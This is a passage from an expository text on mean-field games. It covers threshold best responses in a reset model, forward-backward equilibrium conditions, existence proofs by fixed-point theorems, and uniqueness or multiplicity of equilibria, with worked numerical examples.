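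The argument holds for any fixed z, whether or not the population would produce it. It also holds with a finite horizon and a time-varying average zₜ. The value at the last step is R(x, z_T), which increases with x, and each step of backward induction preserves this property, as each round of value iteration does. The policy then has a separate threshold for each date, except at dates when the agent acts at every level or at none. The last period is one of these exceptions, because the agent always waits then.

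Monotonicity arguments of this type are common in operations research. *Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs* (2026) applies one to a restart problem with incomplete information, where the situation is described by an earlier condition x and the number of steps k since then. Under stochastic monotonicity, if restarting is optimal for some x and k, it is also optimal for any worse condition with the same k.

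### Always acting and never acting

The switching function may not cross zero at all. If D(0) is zero or positive, the agent acts at every level, including 0. Huang and Ma show that this happens exactly when

γ ≤ β·{E[R(X′, z) | x = 0] − R(0, z)}

The condition compares resetting in every period with skipping one reset at level 0. Skipping saves γ today but raises the next period's running cost, on average, by the amount in braces. If the saving is no larger than the discounted increase, even an agent with no risk keeps resetting.

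If D(1) is negative, the agent never acts. This happens when γ exceeds β·[V(1) − V(0)], where V(x) is the expected total cost for an agent who starts at x and never resets. A single reset at the highest risk level then reduces later expected costs by less than γ, and resets at lower levels reduce them by even less. If D(1) = 0, the agent may act at level 1 but nowhere else. Huang and Ma give the policy "never act" the cut-off 1⁺ (just above 1), so that every best response has a cut-off.

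In their simplest example, the running cost is R(x, z) = x·(c + z), and an agent who waits at x is equally likely to land anywhere between x and 1. The agent always acts if γ is at most β(c + z)/2 and never acts if γ exceeds 2β(c + z)/(2 − β). With c = 0.2, β = 0.9 and z = 0.3, these limits are 0.225 and about 0.818.

A reset cost of γ = 0.5 lies between them. The switching function is then about −0.165 at level 0 and −0.070 at level 0.3, reaches zero at about level 0.56, and is about 0.099 at level 1. An agent at level 0.5 waits, even though its risk will rise to 0.75 on average, because it can still reset one period later. The table shows how the cut-off depends on the population's average risk at the same reset cost.

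| Average risk in the population, z | Cut-off |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | never acts |
| 0.3 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0 (always acts) |

The agent takes more care in a riskier population. Huang and Ma prove this for any running cost of the form R₁(x)·R₂(z) by dividing the Bellman equation by R₂(z). This gives the equation of an agent with running cost R₁(x) and reset cost γ/R₂(z). If R₂ increases with z, a riskier population therefore has the same effect on the best response as a lower reset cost. They also show that the cut-off rises continuously with the reset cost between the two corner cases. In the example, the population's equilibrium average is about 0.35.

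A cut-off at 0 complicates equilibrium because resets put a whole group of agents at exactly 0, and they all change their behaviour if the cut-off rises slightly. There is no such group at a cut-off strictly between 0 and 1, so a small shift affects only a few agents, and it doesn't matter what an agent exactly at the cut-off does.

### When there is no single cut-off

The proof uses the monotonicity of both the running cost and the drift. Without monotonicity in the drift, the cut-off structure can fail even if the running cost always increases with risk and risk never falls by itself.

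Suppose a computer's risk level can be 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1. The running cost equals the risk level, the discount factor is 0.9 and a reset costs 6. A computer at 0.4 has a virus that will take it to 1 in the next period unless its user resets it. A computer at 0.6 is old and slow, but its risk level stays the same without a reset, as it does for computers at 0 and 1.

| Risk level | Cost of waiting | Cost of acting | Switching function | Best action |
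| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 6.0 | −6.0 | wait |
| 0.4 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 0.3 | act |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 | −0.6 | wait |
| 1 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 0.3 | act |

The switching function changes sign three times, so any single cut-off leads to a mistake at some level. A cut-off at 0.4 causes a needless reset at 0.6, and a cut-off at 1 lets the virus progress unchecked. The induction fails because the value function is no longer increasing. It is 6.4 at level 0.4 and 6.0 at level 0.6, because a computer at level 0.4 looks better today but has a worse future.

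Economists and control theorists call the property missing here single crossing. D has it if, once positive, D never turns negative at a higher x. With two actions, this is exactly what a threshold policy requires, apart from ties. Proofs usually establish the stronger property that D is increasing, because the averaging in the Bellman equation preserves it more easily. Krishnamurthy (2015) builds a general method on this stronger property in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*. If the cost advantage of the higher action grows with the state, the optimal action never decreases as the state rises.

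With three or more actions, single crossing for every pair of actions is no longer necessary. *Interval Dominance based Structural Results for Markov Decision Process* (2022) gives an example with four states and three actions. Action 3 has a higher immediate reward than action 1 in state 2 but a lower one in state 3, which violates single crossing. The optimal action still never decreases as the state increases. The proof's condition compares action 1 with 2 and action 2 with 3, but not 1 with 3 directly.

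The reset model is also easier than most because acting leads to the same state from every level. When an action shifts the state instead, a monotone value function isn't enough to prove that the optimal policy has a threshold. In *A Structure-aware Online Learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (2018), one action earns an amount r and raises the state i by one. It is worth taking as long as r exceeds V(i) − V(i + 1), the loss of future reward. The proof has to show that this loss doesn't decrease as i increases.

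*Mean Field Games in Nudge Systems for Societal Networks* (2015) considers a value function V whose shape changes at zero surplus. An agent's surplus x rises by w with a probability that depends on the action, and otherwise falls by l. The benefit of a costlier action with better odds is proportional to V(x + w) − V(x − l). This gap grows as x rises towards zero from below and shrinks as x rises above zero. The proof therefore treats positive and negative surpluses separately and finds a threshold on each side, so an agent may choose the costlier action only in a middle range of surpluses.

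### A policy in one number

A general policy for the reset model assigns an action to each of the infinitely many risk levels between 0 and 1, while a threshold policy is specified by the cut-off x* alone. As Krishnamurthy observes, an increasing policy with two actions has to be a step function, so computing it means finding the point where it jumps. In Huang and Ma's example with uniform drift, the Bellman equation reduces to two ordinary equations in two unknowns, v(0) and the cut-off.

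The restriction also helps when the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities and has to learn from experience. The 2018 learning algorithm searches only among threshold policies, so it needs less storage and converges faster than standard methods that search among all policies.

Thresholds would be much less useful if each agent had to keep track of all the others. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) considers a single manager who decides when to replace N machines in various states of wear. The optimal policy has a threshold for each machine, but that threshold depends on the condition of every other machine. With ten machines and ten states of wear, the other nine can be in a billion combinations, each with its own threshold. In the reset model, the other agents matter only through z, so one threshold is enough once z is fixed.

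Each assumed average z thus gives a cut-off, and each cut-off determines how the agents' risk levels develop. Finding an equilibrium then means searching over single numbers instead of whole functions. A similar reduction can work when a policy needs two numbers. In *Stationary Ergodic Mean-field Games of Constrained Singular Controls* (2026), a best response is a pair of boundaries, and both move continuously and in a consistent direction as the population variable changes.

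## Equilibrium as a consistency condition

A best response takes the population flow as given, but the flow depends on everyone's policy. In equilibrium, the policy must be optimal against the flow, and the flow must be the one that results when everyone uses that policy. Checking the second condition requires an equation for the flow that a policy produces.

### Moving the population forward

Let μₜ(s) be the share of the population in state s at step t, and suppose that everyone follows the policy π. The share that is in state s and takes action a is then νₜ(s, a) = μₜ(s)·πₜ(a | s). A fraction Pₜ(s′ | s, a, νₜ) of these people move to state s′. Adding them up over all states s and actions a gives the forward equation:

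μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) Pₜ(s′ | s, a, νₜ)

The calculation begins with the known initial distribution μ₀ and moves one step at a time. In the distancing model, let mₜ be the infected share and pₜ the fraction of healthy people who go out. Seventy per cent of the infected stay infected, and each healthy person who goes out catches the disease with probability 0.8mₜ, so

mₜ₊₁ = 0.7mₜ + 0.8mₜ(1 − mₜ)pₜ

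From an infected share of 40%, the next share is 47.2% if all healthy people go out and 28% if none do.

### One equation forward, one backward

The forward equation requires a policy, which comes from the Bellman equation, and that equation is solved backward in time. At step 0 the distribution μ₀ is known, but choosing a best action requires the value V₁, which depends on the flow at every later step. At the last step there is no future to evaluate, but the reward may depend on the final distribution, which depends on every earlier policy. A single pass through time fails in either direction because the forward equation has an initial condition and the Bellman equation has a terminal one.

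The two-state game of Gomes and colleagues is small enough to write out in full. Let θ(t) again be the fraction of customers with phone company 0, αᵢ the rate at which customers leave company i, and ψ(i, θ) a cost at the final date T. The system is

dθ/dt = (1 − θ)·α₁ − θ·α₀, with θ(0) given

−du(i, t)/dt = min { c(i, θ, α) + α·[u(1 − i, t) − u(i, t)] }, with u(i, T) = ψ(i, θ(T))

The rates α₀ and α₁ are the minimisers in the lower equation, and θ appears in both equations. Gomes and colleagues call this system an initial-terminal value problem.

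Suppose that each company's network gets worse with crowding, so that a customer's running cost is the company's market share plus α²/2 for switching at rate α. There is no bonus and no final cost, 80% of customers start with company 0, and the game lasts one unit of time. Let w be the value difference u(0, t) − u(1, t). As long as w is positive, only customers of company 0 switch, at rate w, and the system reduces to

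dθ/dt = −θw, with θ(0) = 0.8

dw/dt = −(2θ − 1) + w²/2, with w(1) = 0

Solving forward from time 0 requires a guess for w(0). A guess of 0.42 gives w(1) ≈ 0.05, which violates the final condition w(1) = 0. A guess of about 0.394 satisfies it, and company 0's share then falls from 80% to about 67%. The standard theorems on differential equations guarantee a solution when all the conditions are imposed at the same date. They don't cover this case, so the existence of an equilibrium needs its own proof.

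### The best-response map

The proofs start by combining the two equations into a single map, Φ, called the best-response map. Given an assumed flow ν, solving the Bellman equation backwards gives a best-response policy, and putting that policy into the forward equation gives a new flow, Φ(ν). A mean-field equilibrium is a flow with Φ(ν) = ν, together with a policy that is a best response to ν and also produces ν.

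In the phone example, suppose all customers expect company 0's share to stay at 80%. They then begin switching at a rate of about 0.55, and the share falls to 60%. Their wrong forecast made them switch too quickly. In equilibrium, they foresee the share's decline to 67% and switch more slowly.

The distancing model with five periods and no discounting has an equilibrium that one can check by hand. The table shows three applications of the map, starting from an assumed constant 40%.

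| Assumed infected share | Healthy people keep a distance in | Resulting infected share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | periods 1 to 4 | 0.40, 0.28, 0.20, 0.14, 0.10 |
| 0.40, 0.28, 0.20, 0.14, 0.10 | periods 1 to 3 | 0.40, 0.28, 0.20, 0.14, 0.19 |
| 0.40, 0.28, 0.20, 0.14, 0.19 | periods 1 to 3 | 0.40, 0.28, 0.20, 0.14, 0.19 |

The map leaves the flow in the last row unchanged. By the fourth period the infected share has fallen to 14%, below the 25% cut-off that applies one step before the end, so people go out and infections rise again. Repeating the map doesn't always converge, but an equilibrium may exist even when it doesn't.

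### Existence when the best response is unique

By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set in finitely many dimensions into itself sends at least one point to itself. In one dimension, the graph of a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

Huang and Ma use this argument for the reset model. Let Γ(z) be the long-run average risk when everyone uses the cut-off that is optimal for an assumed average z. They prove that Γ is continuous if the reset cost is high enough that no z makes a cut-off of 0 optimal, and Brouwer's theorem then gives an equilibrium. In the uniform-drift example, the cost is high enough when it is above 0.54.

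The reset cost of 0.5 used earlier therefore falls just outside the theorem's conditions, but the argument is easy to repair. Γ is continuous until z reaches about 0.91, where the cut-off reaches 0 and Γ jumps. Over that range Γ falls from 1 to about 0.25, so Γ(z) = z at some point before the jump.

For the two-state game, the unknown is a path θ(t) instead of a number. Gomes and colleagues take a continuous path, solve backwards for the values, find the best switching rates and solve forwards for a new path. The unique best rates vary continuously with the values, so the new path depends continuously on the old one. The best rates also have a common upper bound, which puts the same limit on the steepness of every new path. The paths within this limit form a convex set, and by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem any sequence of them has a convergent subsequence. This compactness replaces the "closed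 and bounded" condition used in finite dimensions. Gomes and colleagues cite Brouwer's theorem here, but a set of paths requires Schauder's extension of it.

Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one equilibrium, but it needs the stronger assumption that the best-response map always brings two flows closer together by at least a fixed factor. Guo and Laurière prove a version for finite models, assuming that every flow has a unique best response and that this response varies only slightly with the flow. They call the assumption restrictive. With finitely many actions, it forces the best response to be the same for every flow, because a unique best response takes one definite action in each state and can't pass continuously from one action to another.

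Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026) state in *Bench-MFG*, a set of test problems for algorithms, that no interesting game with discrete states and actions has this contraction property. In their own contractive example, the penalty for moving is larger than anything a player could gain by escaping a crowd, so everyone always stays put.

### Existence when best responses tie

Ties between actions are unavoidable in finite models. Neumann (2019), in *Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space*, proves this with a short topological argument. The set of population distributions against which a given deterministic policy is optimal is closed, because values change continuously with the distribution. There are finitely many such sets, and together they cover the connected space of all distributions. If more than one is non-empty, they can't all be disjoint. So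 either one policy is optimal everywhere and the game is trivial, or two policies are both optimal at some distribution.

At a tie, any rule for selecting a single best response may jump, and Brouwer's theorem no longer applies. Kakutani's theorem avoids the selection by working with a map that assigns a whole set to each point. It guarantees a point that belongs to its own set under three conditions, provided the domain is again convex and compact:

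- Every set is non-empty.
- Every set is convex.
- The graph is closed. If a sequence of points converges, and a sequence of members of their sets converges too, the limit of the members belongs to the set of the limit point.

Guo and Laurière apply the theorem to policies. Given a policy π, they compute the flow that results when everyone uses it, and then the set of policies that take only optimal actions against that flow. The set is non-empty because at least one of finitely many actions is always optimal. It is convex because a mixture of optimal actions is optimal. The map from π to this set has a closed graph because the value of each action changes continuously with π, so an action that is optimal along a convergent sequence of policies is still optimal in the limit. The theorem then gives a policy that is a best response to the flow it generates. The proof requires only that there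 are finitely many states, actions and steps, and that rewards and transition probabilities are continuous in the population distribution.

The proof requires optimal actions in every state, even states the agent will never reach. Without this requirement, the set of optimal policies might not be convex. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and both ways are equally good if it acts well afterwards. Under one policy, the agent goes left but would act badly on the right. Under another, it goes right but would act badly on the left. Both policies are optimal from the start. A policy that mixes them with equal probability in every state is not optimal, because the agent acts badly half the time wherever it ends up.

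Neumann uses Kakutani's theorem to prove that continuous-time games with discounting have stationary equilibria, in which the policy and the distribution stay constant. The premises are again mild. Rewards must be continuous in the distribution, and transition rates must be Lipschitz continuous in it, which limits how fast the rates can change as the distribution changes. Like the other proofs in this family, this one does not show how to find the equilibrium.

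Without continuity, an equilibrium may not exist. *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion* (Cabannes, Laurière and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with two roads and a travel time that jumps. To illustrate how this can happen, suppose road A takes 10 minutes if at most half the drivers use it and 30 minutes otherwise, while road B always takes 20. If at most half the drivers are on A, those on B want to switch to A, and if more than half are on A, those on A want to switch to B, so no division of the drivers is an equilibrium, even with mixed policies. If the travel time on A instead rose continuously from 10 to 30 minutes, however steeply, there would be an equilibrium at the point where it equalled 20.

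### Why equilibrium may need a precise split

The equilibrium that Kakutani's theorem guarantees may be a mixed policy, and some games have no other kind. Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example. Everyone starts in the centre, moves either left or right, and then incurs a cost equal to the share of the population on the same side. If 60% go left, the cost is 0.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right, so the best response is to go right. But if everyone goes right, the right becomes the worse side. In the only equilibrium, half the population goes each way and everyone incurs a cost of 0.5. A deterministic policy sends the whole population to one side, so it cannot be an equilibrium.

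The split need not be even. Guo and Laurière describe a congestion game in which action a has a baseline reward u(a), less λ times the share of people who choose it. Suppose λ = 1 and the baselines are 1.0 for route 1 and 0.6 for route 2. With a fraction p on route 1, the advantage of route 1 is

(1.0 − p) − (0.6 − (1 − p)) = 1.4 − 2p

This is the switching function of the game, and it is zero at p = 0.7, where both routes give a reward of 0.3. When 65% of drivers take route 1, its reward is higher by 0.1, so everybody prefers it. When 75% take it, everybody prefers route 2. If the baseline on route 2 were −0.2 instead, route 1 would be better even with everyone on it, and the equilibrium would be deterministic.

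The probability of 0.7 for route 1 comes from the consistency condition, since the two routes are equally good only when drivers split 70–30. An individual driver is indifferent between the routes and so has no reason to choose that exact probability. The flow is the same whether each driver randomises or 70% of them always take route 1.

Over time, indifference determines the distribution and the forward equation then determines the split. Take the distancing model with an infinite horizon and a discount factor of 0.9. If all healthy people go out, the infected share settles at 62.5%, and everyone would rather keep a distance. If all keep a distance, the disease dies out, and everyone would rather go out. A stationary equilibrium in which the disease persists must therefore sit exactly at the agent's cut-off, an infected share of about 12.8%. For the share to stay there, new infections must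 equal recoveries:

0.8 × 0.128 × (1 − 0.128) × p = 0.3 × 0.128

This gives p ≈ 0.43, so 43% of healthy people go out in each period.

Such equilibria are easier to find because, as Neumann proves, the optimal stationary policies against a given distribution are exactly the mixtures of the optimal deterministic ones. One can therefore compare finitely many deterministic policies, identify the distributions at which two or more of them are optimal, and look there for a mixture of those policies that keeps the distribution constant.

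### One distribution, many policies

The stationary distribution determines the policy in the distancing example, but not in every game. Neumann points out that several policies may be optimal against the same distribution and may all reproduce it. *A Myopic Adjustment Process for Mean Field Games with Finite State and Action Space* (2020), also by Neumann, has an example with two good states and a bad one. Agents in a good state earn a reward but risk falling into the bad state, and the risk rises with crowding. They may also try to change to the other good state. Agents in the bad state recover into either good state with equal probability.

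Infinitely many mixed equilibria have the same distribution. In each, agents in both good states choose to change with equal probability. The two good states are equally attractive and contain equally many agents, so the moves in one direction cancel those in the other. An observer who records only how many agents are in each state can't distinguish a population in which nobody tries to change from one in which half of the agents do.

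Conversely, a stationary policy may have more than one stationary distribution. If nobody ever leaves their state, for example, every distribution is stationary. Neumann therefore defines an equilibrium as a pair consisting of a policy and a distribution.

### The reset model in equilibrium

Agents in the reset model don't need to mix here, because the share of agents exactly at a cut-off strictly between 0 and 1 is zero. Huang and Ma reduce the equilibrium to three equations in the cut-off x*, the average risk z and the value v(0) of an agent at zero risk. They do this for running cost x(0.2 + z), discount factor β = 0.9, reset cost γ = 0.5 and uniform upward jumps. Let k = 0.2 + z be the running cost per unit of risk.

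**The population.** Let q be the share of agents at exactly 0. All of them were above the cut-off one period earlier, so in a steady state the share above the cut-off is also q. With uniform jumps, the forward equation gives a density of q/(1 − x) below the cut-off and a constant density of q/(1 − x*) above it. The shares must add up to 1, so q = 1/(2 − ln(1 − x*)), and the average risk is

z = q·[(1 − x*)/2 − ln(1 − x*)]

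**Indifference at the cut-off.** An agent at x* who resets now faces a cost of βv(0) + γ beyond the current running cost. An agent who waits lands above the cut-off, at (1 + x*)/2 on average, and resets one period later. Waiting postpones the cost of resetting, which saves (1 − β)·(βv(0) + γ), but adds a period at high risk. At x* the two effects are equal:

(1 − β)·(βv(0) + γ) = βk(1 + x*)/2

**The value below the cut-off.** For an agent who waits, the Bellman equation contains an average of v over all higher levels. Huang and Ma turn it into a differential equation and solve it:

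v(x) = (1 − x)^(β−1)·[v(0) − B] + B + 2kx/(2 − β), where B = βk/((1 − β)(2 − β))

At x* this must equal the cost of resetting there, βv(0) + kx* + γ.

Given a trial value of x*, the population equation determines z and hence k. The indifference condition and the value equation then each give a value for v(0), and these two values agree at equilibrium.

| Trial cut-off | Average risk z | v(0) from indifference | v(0) from the value equation |
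| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 2.69 | 3.86 |
| 0.40 | 0.323 | 3.10 | 3.63 |
| 0.4852 | 0.3459 | 3.498 | 3.498 |
| 0.60 | 0.383 | 4.11 | 3.43 |

The equilibrium cut-off is 0.4852, the average risk is 0.3459 and the value at zero risk is 3.498. In each period about 37.5% of agents are at 0, another 37.5% are above the cut-off and about to reset, and the remaining 25% are in between. An agent resets once every 2.66 periods on average.

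Huang and Ma's definition of a stationary equilibrium also requires that the population can reach the stationary distribution, meaning that the distribution of an agent's state converges to it from any starting level under the equilibrium policy. With a cut-off strictly between 0 and 1, this convergence is geometric, because each reset erases the effect of the agent's earlier history.

They also calculate that raising the reset cost from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the equilibrium cut-off by about 0.012 and the average risk by about 0.003. Agents reset later when resetting costs more, but this makes the population riskier, which gives each agent a reason to reset sooner. Huang and Ma prove that this feedback never reverses the direct effect in their model with R = R₁(x)·R₂(z) and R₂ increasing, as long as the original reset cost is high enough for their existence theorem and the original cut-off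 lies strictly between 0 and 1.

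## When there is one equilibrium and when there are several

Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems guarantee at least one equilibrium but don't limit the number. The number depends largely on whether agents prefer to avoid or imitate one another. Drivers who avoid busy roads have only one equilibrium distribution across the roads, but people who want to use the same messaging app as their friends could all end up on any one of several apps.

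### The monotonicity condition

The standard condition for uniqueness is due to Lasry and Lions. In the version that Guo and Laurière use for finite models, the transition probabilities must not depend on the mean field. In addition, for any two different distributions ν and ν′ of states and actions, the rewards at every step must satisfy

Σ [r(s, a, ν) − r(s, a, ν′)]·[ν(s, a) − ν′(s, a)] < 0

The sum runs over all states s and actions a. The second bracket is positive where ν has more agents than ν′, and the first bracket is the difference in reward there. The inequality therefore means that, on balance, rewards fall where the number of agents increases.

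Local congestion is the simplest example. If the reward is r⁰(s, a) − λν(s, a) with λ > 0, the baseline r⁰ cancels and the sum is −λ·Σ [ν(s, a) − ν′(s, a)]², which is negative unless ν and ν′ are equal. In the two-route game with λ = 1, comparing a 70–30 split with a 60–40 split gives −(0.1² + 0.1²) = −0.02.

The proof of uniqueness takes a few lines. Suppose that (π, ν) and (π′, ν′) are both equilibria with the same initial distribution. Write ⟨r(ν), ν′⟩ for the sum of rₜ(s, a, νₜ)·ν′ₜ(s, a) over all steps, states and actions. This is the expected total reward of an agent who uses π′ while the population follows ν. Each policy is optimal against its own flow, so

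⟨r(ν), ν⟩ ≥ ⟨r(ν), ν′⟩

⟨r(ν′), ν′⟩ ≥ ⟨r(ν′), ν⟩

Adding the two inequalities and collecting the terms on the left gives

⟨r(ν) − r(ν′), ν − ν′⟩ ≥ 0

Under the monotonicity condition, the left-hand side is negative unless ν = ν′. The two equilibria therefore have the same population flow.

The proof requires transitions that don't depend on the mean field because it uses ν′ to describe an agent who deviates to π′ alone. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the distancing model, where a lone deviator's chance of infection depends on how many other people are infected and so differs from what it would be if everyone used π′.

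A game that satisfies the condition has at most one equilibrium, and may have none. For example, the game with two roads and a jump in travel time still has no equilibrium when a little ordinary congestion is added to both roads, even though it then satisfies the condition.

### One flow, but perhaps several policies

A flow of states and actions determines the policy in every state that contains agents, because πₜ(a | s) is the share of agents in s who take action a. Under the condition above, two equilibrium policies can therefore differ only in states that no agents reach. Guo and Laurière add that the policy is also unique if the flow has a single best response.

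When rewards depend only on how many agents are in each state, agents can sometimes act differently without changing any rewards. Suppose two equally convenient doors lead into the same room. Any split between the doors puts the same number of people in the room, so changing the split leaves all rewards unchanged and makes the sum zero. Such a game can satisfy only a weak form of the condition, with "≤" in place of "<". Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026) point out in *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games* that the weak form generally isn't enough for uniqueness. In the extreme case, rewards don't depend on the population at all, so the sum is always zero. If two rooms are then equally attractive, every division of people between them is an equilibrium.

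Aydın and colleagues assume that transitions don't depend on the population and that rewards vary smoothly enough with it. Under these assumptions, they rewrite these equilibria as the zeros of a monotone operator. Such zeros form a convex set, so any mixture of two equilibrium flows is also an equilibrium flow.

Guo and Laurière also mention displacement monotonicity, a different condition that can give uniqueness over any time horizon, including in some models of crowd motion. It applies to positions in continuous space and compares marginal costs. Let g(x, μ) be the cost of position x when the population has distribution μ, and g′ its slope in x. The condition is

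E[(g′(X, μ) − g′(Y, μ′))·(X − Y)] ≥ 0

for all random positions X and Y with distributions μ and μ′, however they are paired.

Suppose agents want to finish close to the population's average position m, with a final cost of (x − m)²/2. The slope of this cost is x − m. If X and Y are final positions in two populations with averages m and m′, the expected product of X − Y and the difference in slopes is the variance of X − Y, which is never negative. The Lasry-Lions condition fails because its sum would have to be positive for costs, but it equals −(m − m′)². There is still only one equilibrium if moving at speed α costs α²/2. Each agent's best speed is the gap between m and the position where the agent expects to finish. If m is the true average, these gaps average to zero, so the population's average stays where it started.

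### One crossing in the reset model

In the reset model, an agent's risk level depends only on its own actions and on chance. With running cost x·(0.2 + z), the Lasry-Lions sum at each step is −(zₜ − z′ₜ)². So if the horizon is finite, any two equilibria that start from the same distribution have the same path of average risk.

This argument compares agents that start from the same distribution, so it doesn't carry over to stationary equilibria with discounting, each of which starts from its own stationary distribution. Huang and Ma instead use the order of the risk levels, for running costs of the form R₁(x)·R₂(z) with R₂ strictly increasing. With these costs, a higher average risk lowers the agent's cut-off, as shown earlier.

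A lower cut-off in turn lowers average risk. Risk never falls between resets, so lowering the cut-off removes periods from the end of some runs, when risk is highest. Huang and Ma prove that the long-run average cannot rise as a result. With a reset cost of 0.5, the two effects combine as follows.

| Assumed average risk | Best cut-off | Resulting average risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | never acts | 1.00 |
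| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 0.346 | 0.485 | 0.346 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 1.00 | 0 (always acts) | 0 |

The map Γ from assumed to resulting average risk is decreasing, so its graph can cross the diagonal at most once. If there were two equilibria z₁ < z₂, then z₂ = Γ(z₂) ≤ Γ(z₁) = z₁, contradicting z₁ < z₂. The proof doesn't rely on Γ being continuous, so it also works at a reset cost of 0.5, where Γ jumps.

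### What a higher reset cost does

Because there is only one equilibrium, we can ask how it changes when the reset cost rises. The cut-off and the average risk both rise, and Huang and Ma prove that the agents' expected costs rise too. To see why the cut-off rises, suppose it didn't. The average risk wouldn't rise either, so agents would face a higher reset cost in a population no riskier than before. Their best cut-off would then be higher, which contradicts the assumption.

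At a reset cost of 0.5, Huang and Ma's derivatives with respect to that cost are 1.163 for the cut-off and 0.336 for the average risk. If the average risk stayed fixed, the cut-off's derivative would be about 1.68. It is smaller because a higher reset cost also raises the average risk, and each extra 0.01 of average risk lowers the best cut-off by about 0.015. This feedback cancels roughly 30% of the direct effect.

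The expected total cost of an agent at zero risk rises at a rate of 4.56. About 3.48 of this is the agent's own expected number of resets, with later ones discounted. The remaining 1.08 arises because the other agents now reset later. The agent's change of cut-off adds nothing at the margin, because the old cut-off was already optimal.

### Safety in numbers

Guo and Laurière give an example with several equilibria, in which animals try to avoid predators. An animal's state is the site where it is, and its action is the site to go to next. After an initial move, which earns nothing, an animal that stays at site i receives

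rⁱ·(1 − ‖ν − δᵢ‖²/2)

Here δᵢ is the distribution in which the whole herd is at site i and stays there, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared differences. The reward is rⁱ if the whole herd is staying at i and zero if it is staying at another site. Moving earns no reward, and an animal away from the herd may fail to reach the site it chooses.

Suppose site A gives a reward of 1.5 per step and site B gives 0.5, with ten steps after the initial move. If the whole herd is at A, each animal earns 15. If the whole herd is at B, each earns only 5, but an animal that goes to A alone earns nothing. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. Guo and Laurière verify this for the site with the highest reward, and the same calculation works for any other site.

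If there is only one step after the initial move, a split herd is also an equilibrium. Let p be the share of animals at A. The rewards are 1.5·[1 − (1 − p)²] at A and 0.5·(1 − p²) at B, which are equal when p is about 0.18. This equilibrium is unstable, because every animal prefers A when 20% of the herd is there and B when only 15% is at A.

This game violates the monotonicity condition. Comparing a herd at A with a herd at B gives a sum of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, but the condition requires a negative sum.

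### Strategic complementarities

Economists say that a game has strategic complementarities if higher choices by others make a higher choice more worthwhile. Adlakha and Johari (2010), in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, give examples such as firms trying to settle on a common standard and users maintaining their profiles in a recommendation system. For games stated in costs, the corresponding term is "submodular". Dianetti, Ferrari and colleagues (2019), in *Submodular Mean Field Games*, define it by

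f(x̄, μ̄) − f(x, μ̄) ≤ f(x̄, μ) − f(x, μ)

for any two states x̄ ≥ x and any two distributions such that μ̄ gives at least as high a chance as μ of exceeding any level. In words, the extra cost of being in a higher state is smaller when the others are higher too. If the cost depends smoothly on the state x and the population average z, this means that ∂²f/∂x∂z ≤ 0. In the reset model with running cost x·(0.2 + z), this derivative is +1, so the model is not submodular.

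Whether protecting a computer helps more or less when the neighbours are careless depends on how breaches happen. If malware has to arrive from a neighbour's machine and then find a weakness in one's own, the risk is proportional to xz, so protection helps more when the neighbours are careless, as in the reset model. If a breach can start independently at either machine, with probabilities x and z, the chance of at least one is x + z − xz. Protection then helps less when the neighbours are careless, because a breach is likely anyway. Adlakha and Johari model network security as a game with complementarities, meaning that protection helps more when others are protected.

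In a submodular game, the best-response map is increasing. Dianetti and colleagues prove this for states on a line by comparing two paths with the same random disturbances: X, the best path against a lower flow μ, and X̄, the best path against a higher flow μ̄. If X runs above X̄ for a while, they swap that part of the two paths.

- An agent on X̄ could have followed X during that stretch. Since X̄ is optimal against μ̄, doing so would not have reduced the agent's cost.
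- By submodularity, the extra cost of the higher stretch is at least as large against μ. An agent on X therefore loses nothing by following the lower path there.
- The proof assumes that each flow has only one best path. X must therefore already be the lower path throughout.

Tarski's fixed-point theorem then guarantees an equilibrium, including a lowest and a highest one, without requiring continuity. In one dimension, an increasing function can jump only upwards, so its graph can't pass from above the diagonal to below it without meeting the diagonal. *A unifying framework for submodular mean field games* (2022) extends this approach to a wider range of problems.

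Dianetti and colleagues give an example with a discontinuous cost. Moving at speed a costs a²/2. The final cost is (x − 1)² if the population's average final position is at least 0, and x² otherwise. Suppose everyone starts at −0.5 and has one unit of time, with no random disturbances. If they expect a negative average, they all finish at about −0.17. If they expect a positive one, they all finish at 0.5. Either forecast is correct if everyone shares it, so both outcomes are equilibria.

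A game with complementarity can have several equilibria, but it doesn't have to. The agents who want to finish near the average position have a submodular cost, but their game has only one equilibrium.

The reset model can have several equilibria if the effect of the population is reversed. Huang and Ma suggest competition for market share, where each player faces more pressure when others improve, but leave this case for future work. Suppose x measures how far a firm's product has fallen behind, a reset is an upgrade that costs 0.5, and the running cost is x·(0.9 − 0.6z). Falling behind then costs a firm less when its rivals have also fallen behind.

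In the lowest equilibrium, firms upgrade at a cut-off of about 0.26 and the average level is about 0.29. In the highest, no firm ever upgrades and every product drifts to level 1. A third equilibrium lies between them, with an average level of about 0.99. Firms are better off in the highest equilibrium, where their cost per period is 0.30, than in the lowest, where it is 0.43. This agrees with a result by Dianetti and colleagues, who show that the highest equilibrium has the lowest cost if costs fall as the population moves higher. If costs rise instead, the lowest equilibrium has the lowest cost. In general, neither of the two has to be the one with the lowest cost.

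### Predictions from several equilibria

A model with several equilibria can still rule out many outcomes. Adlakha and Johari show that their smallest and largest equilibria bound every equilibrium in which agents in higher states take higher actions. When these two equilibria are close together, it matters little which equilibrium occurs.

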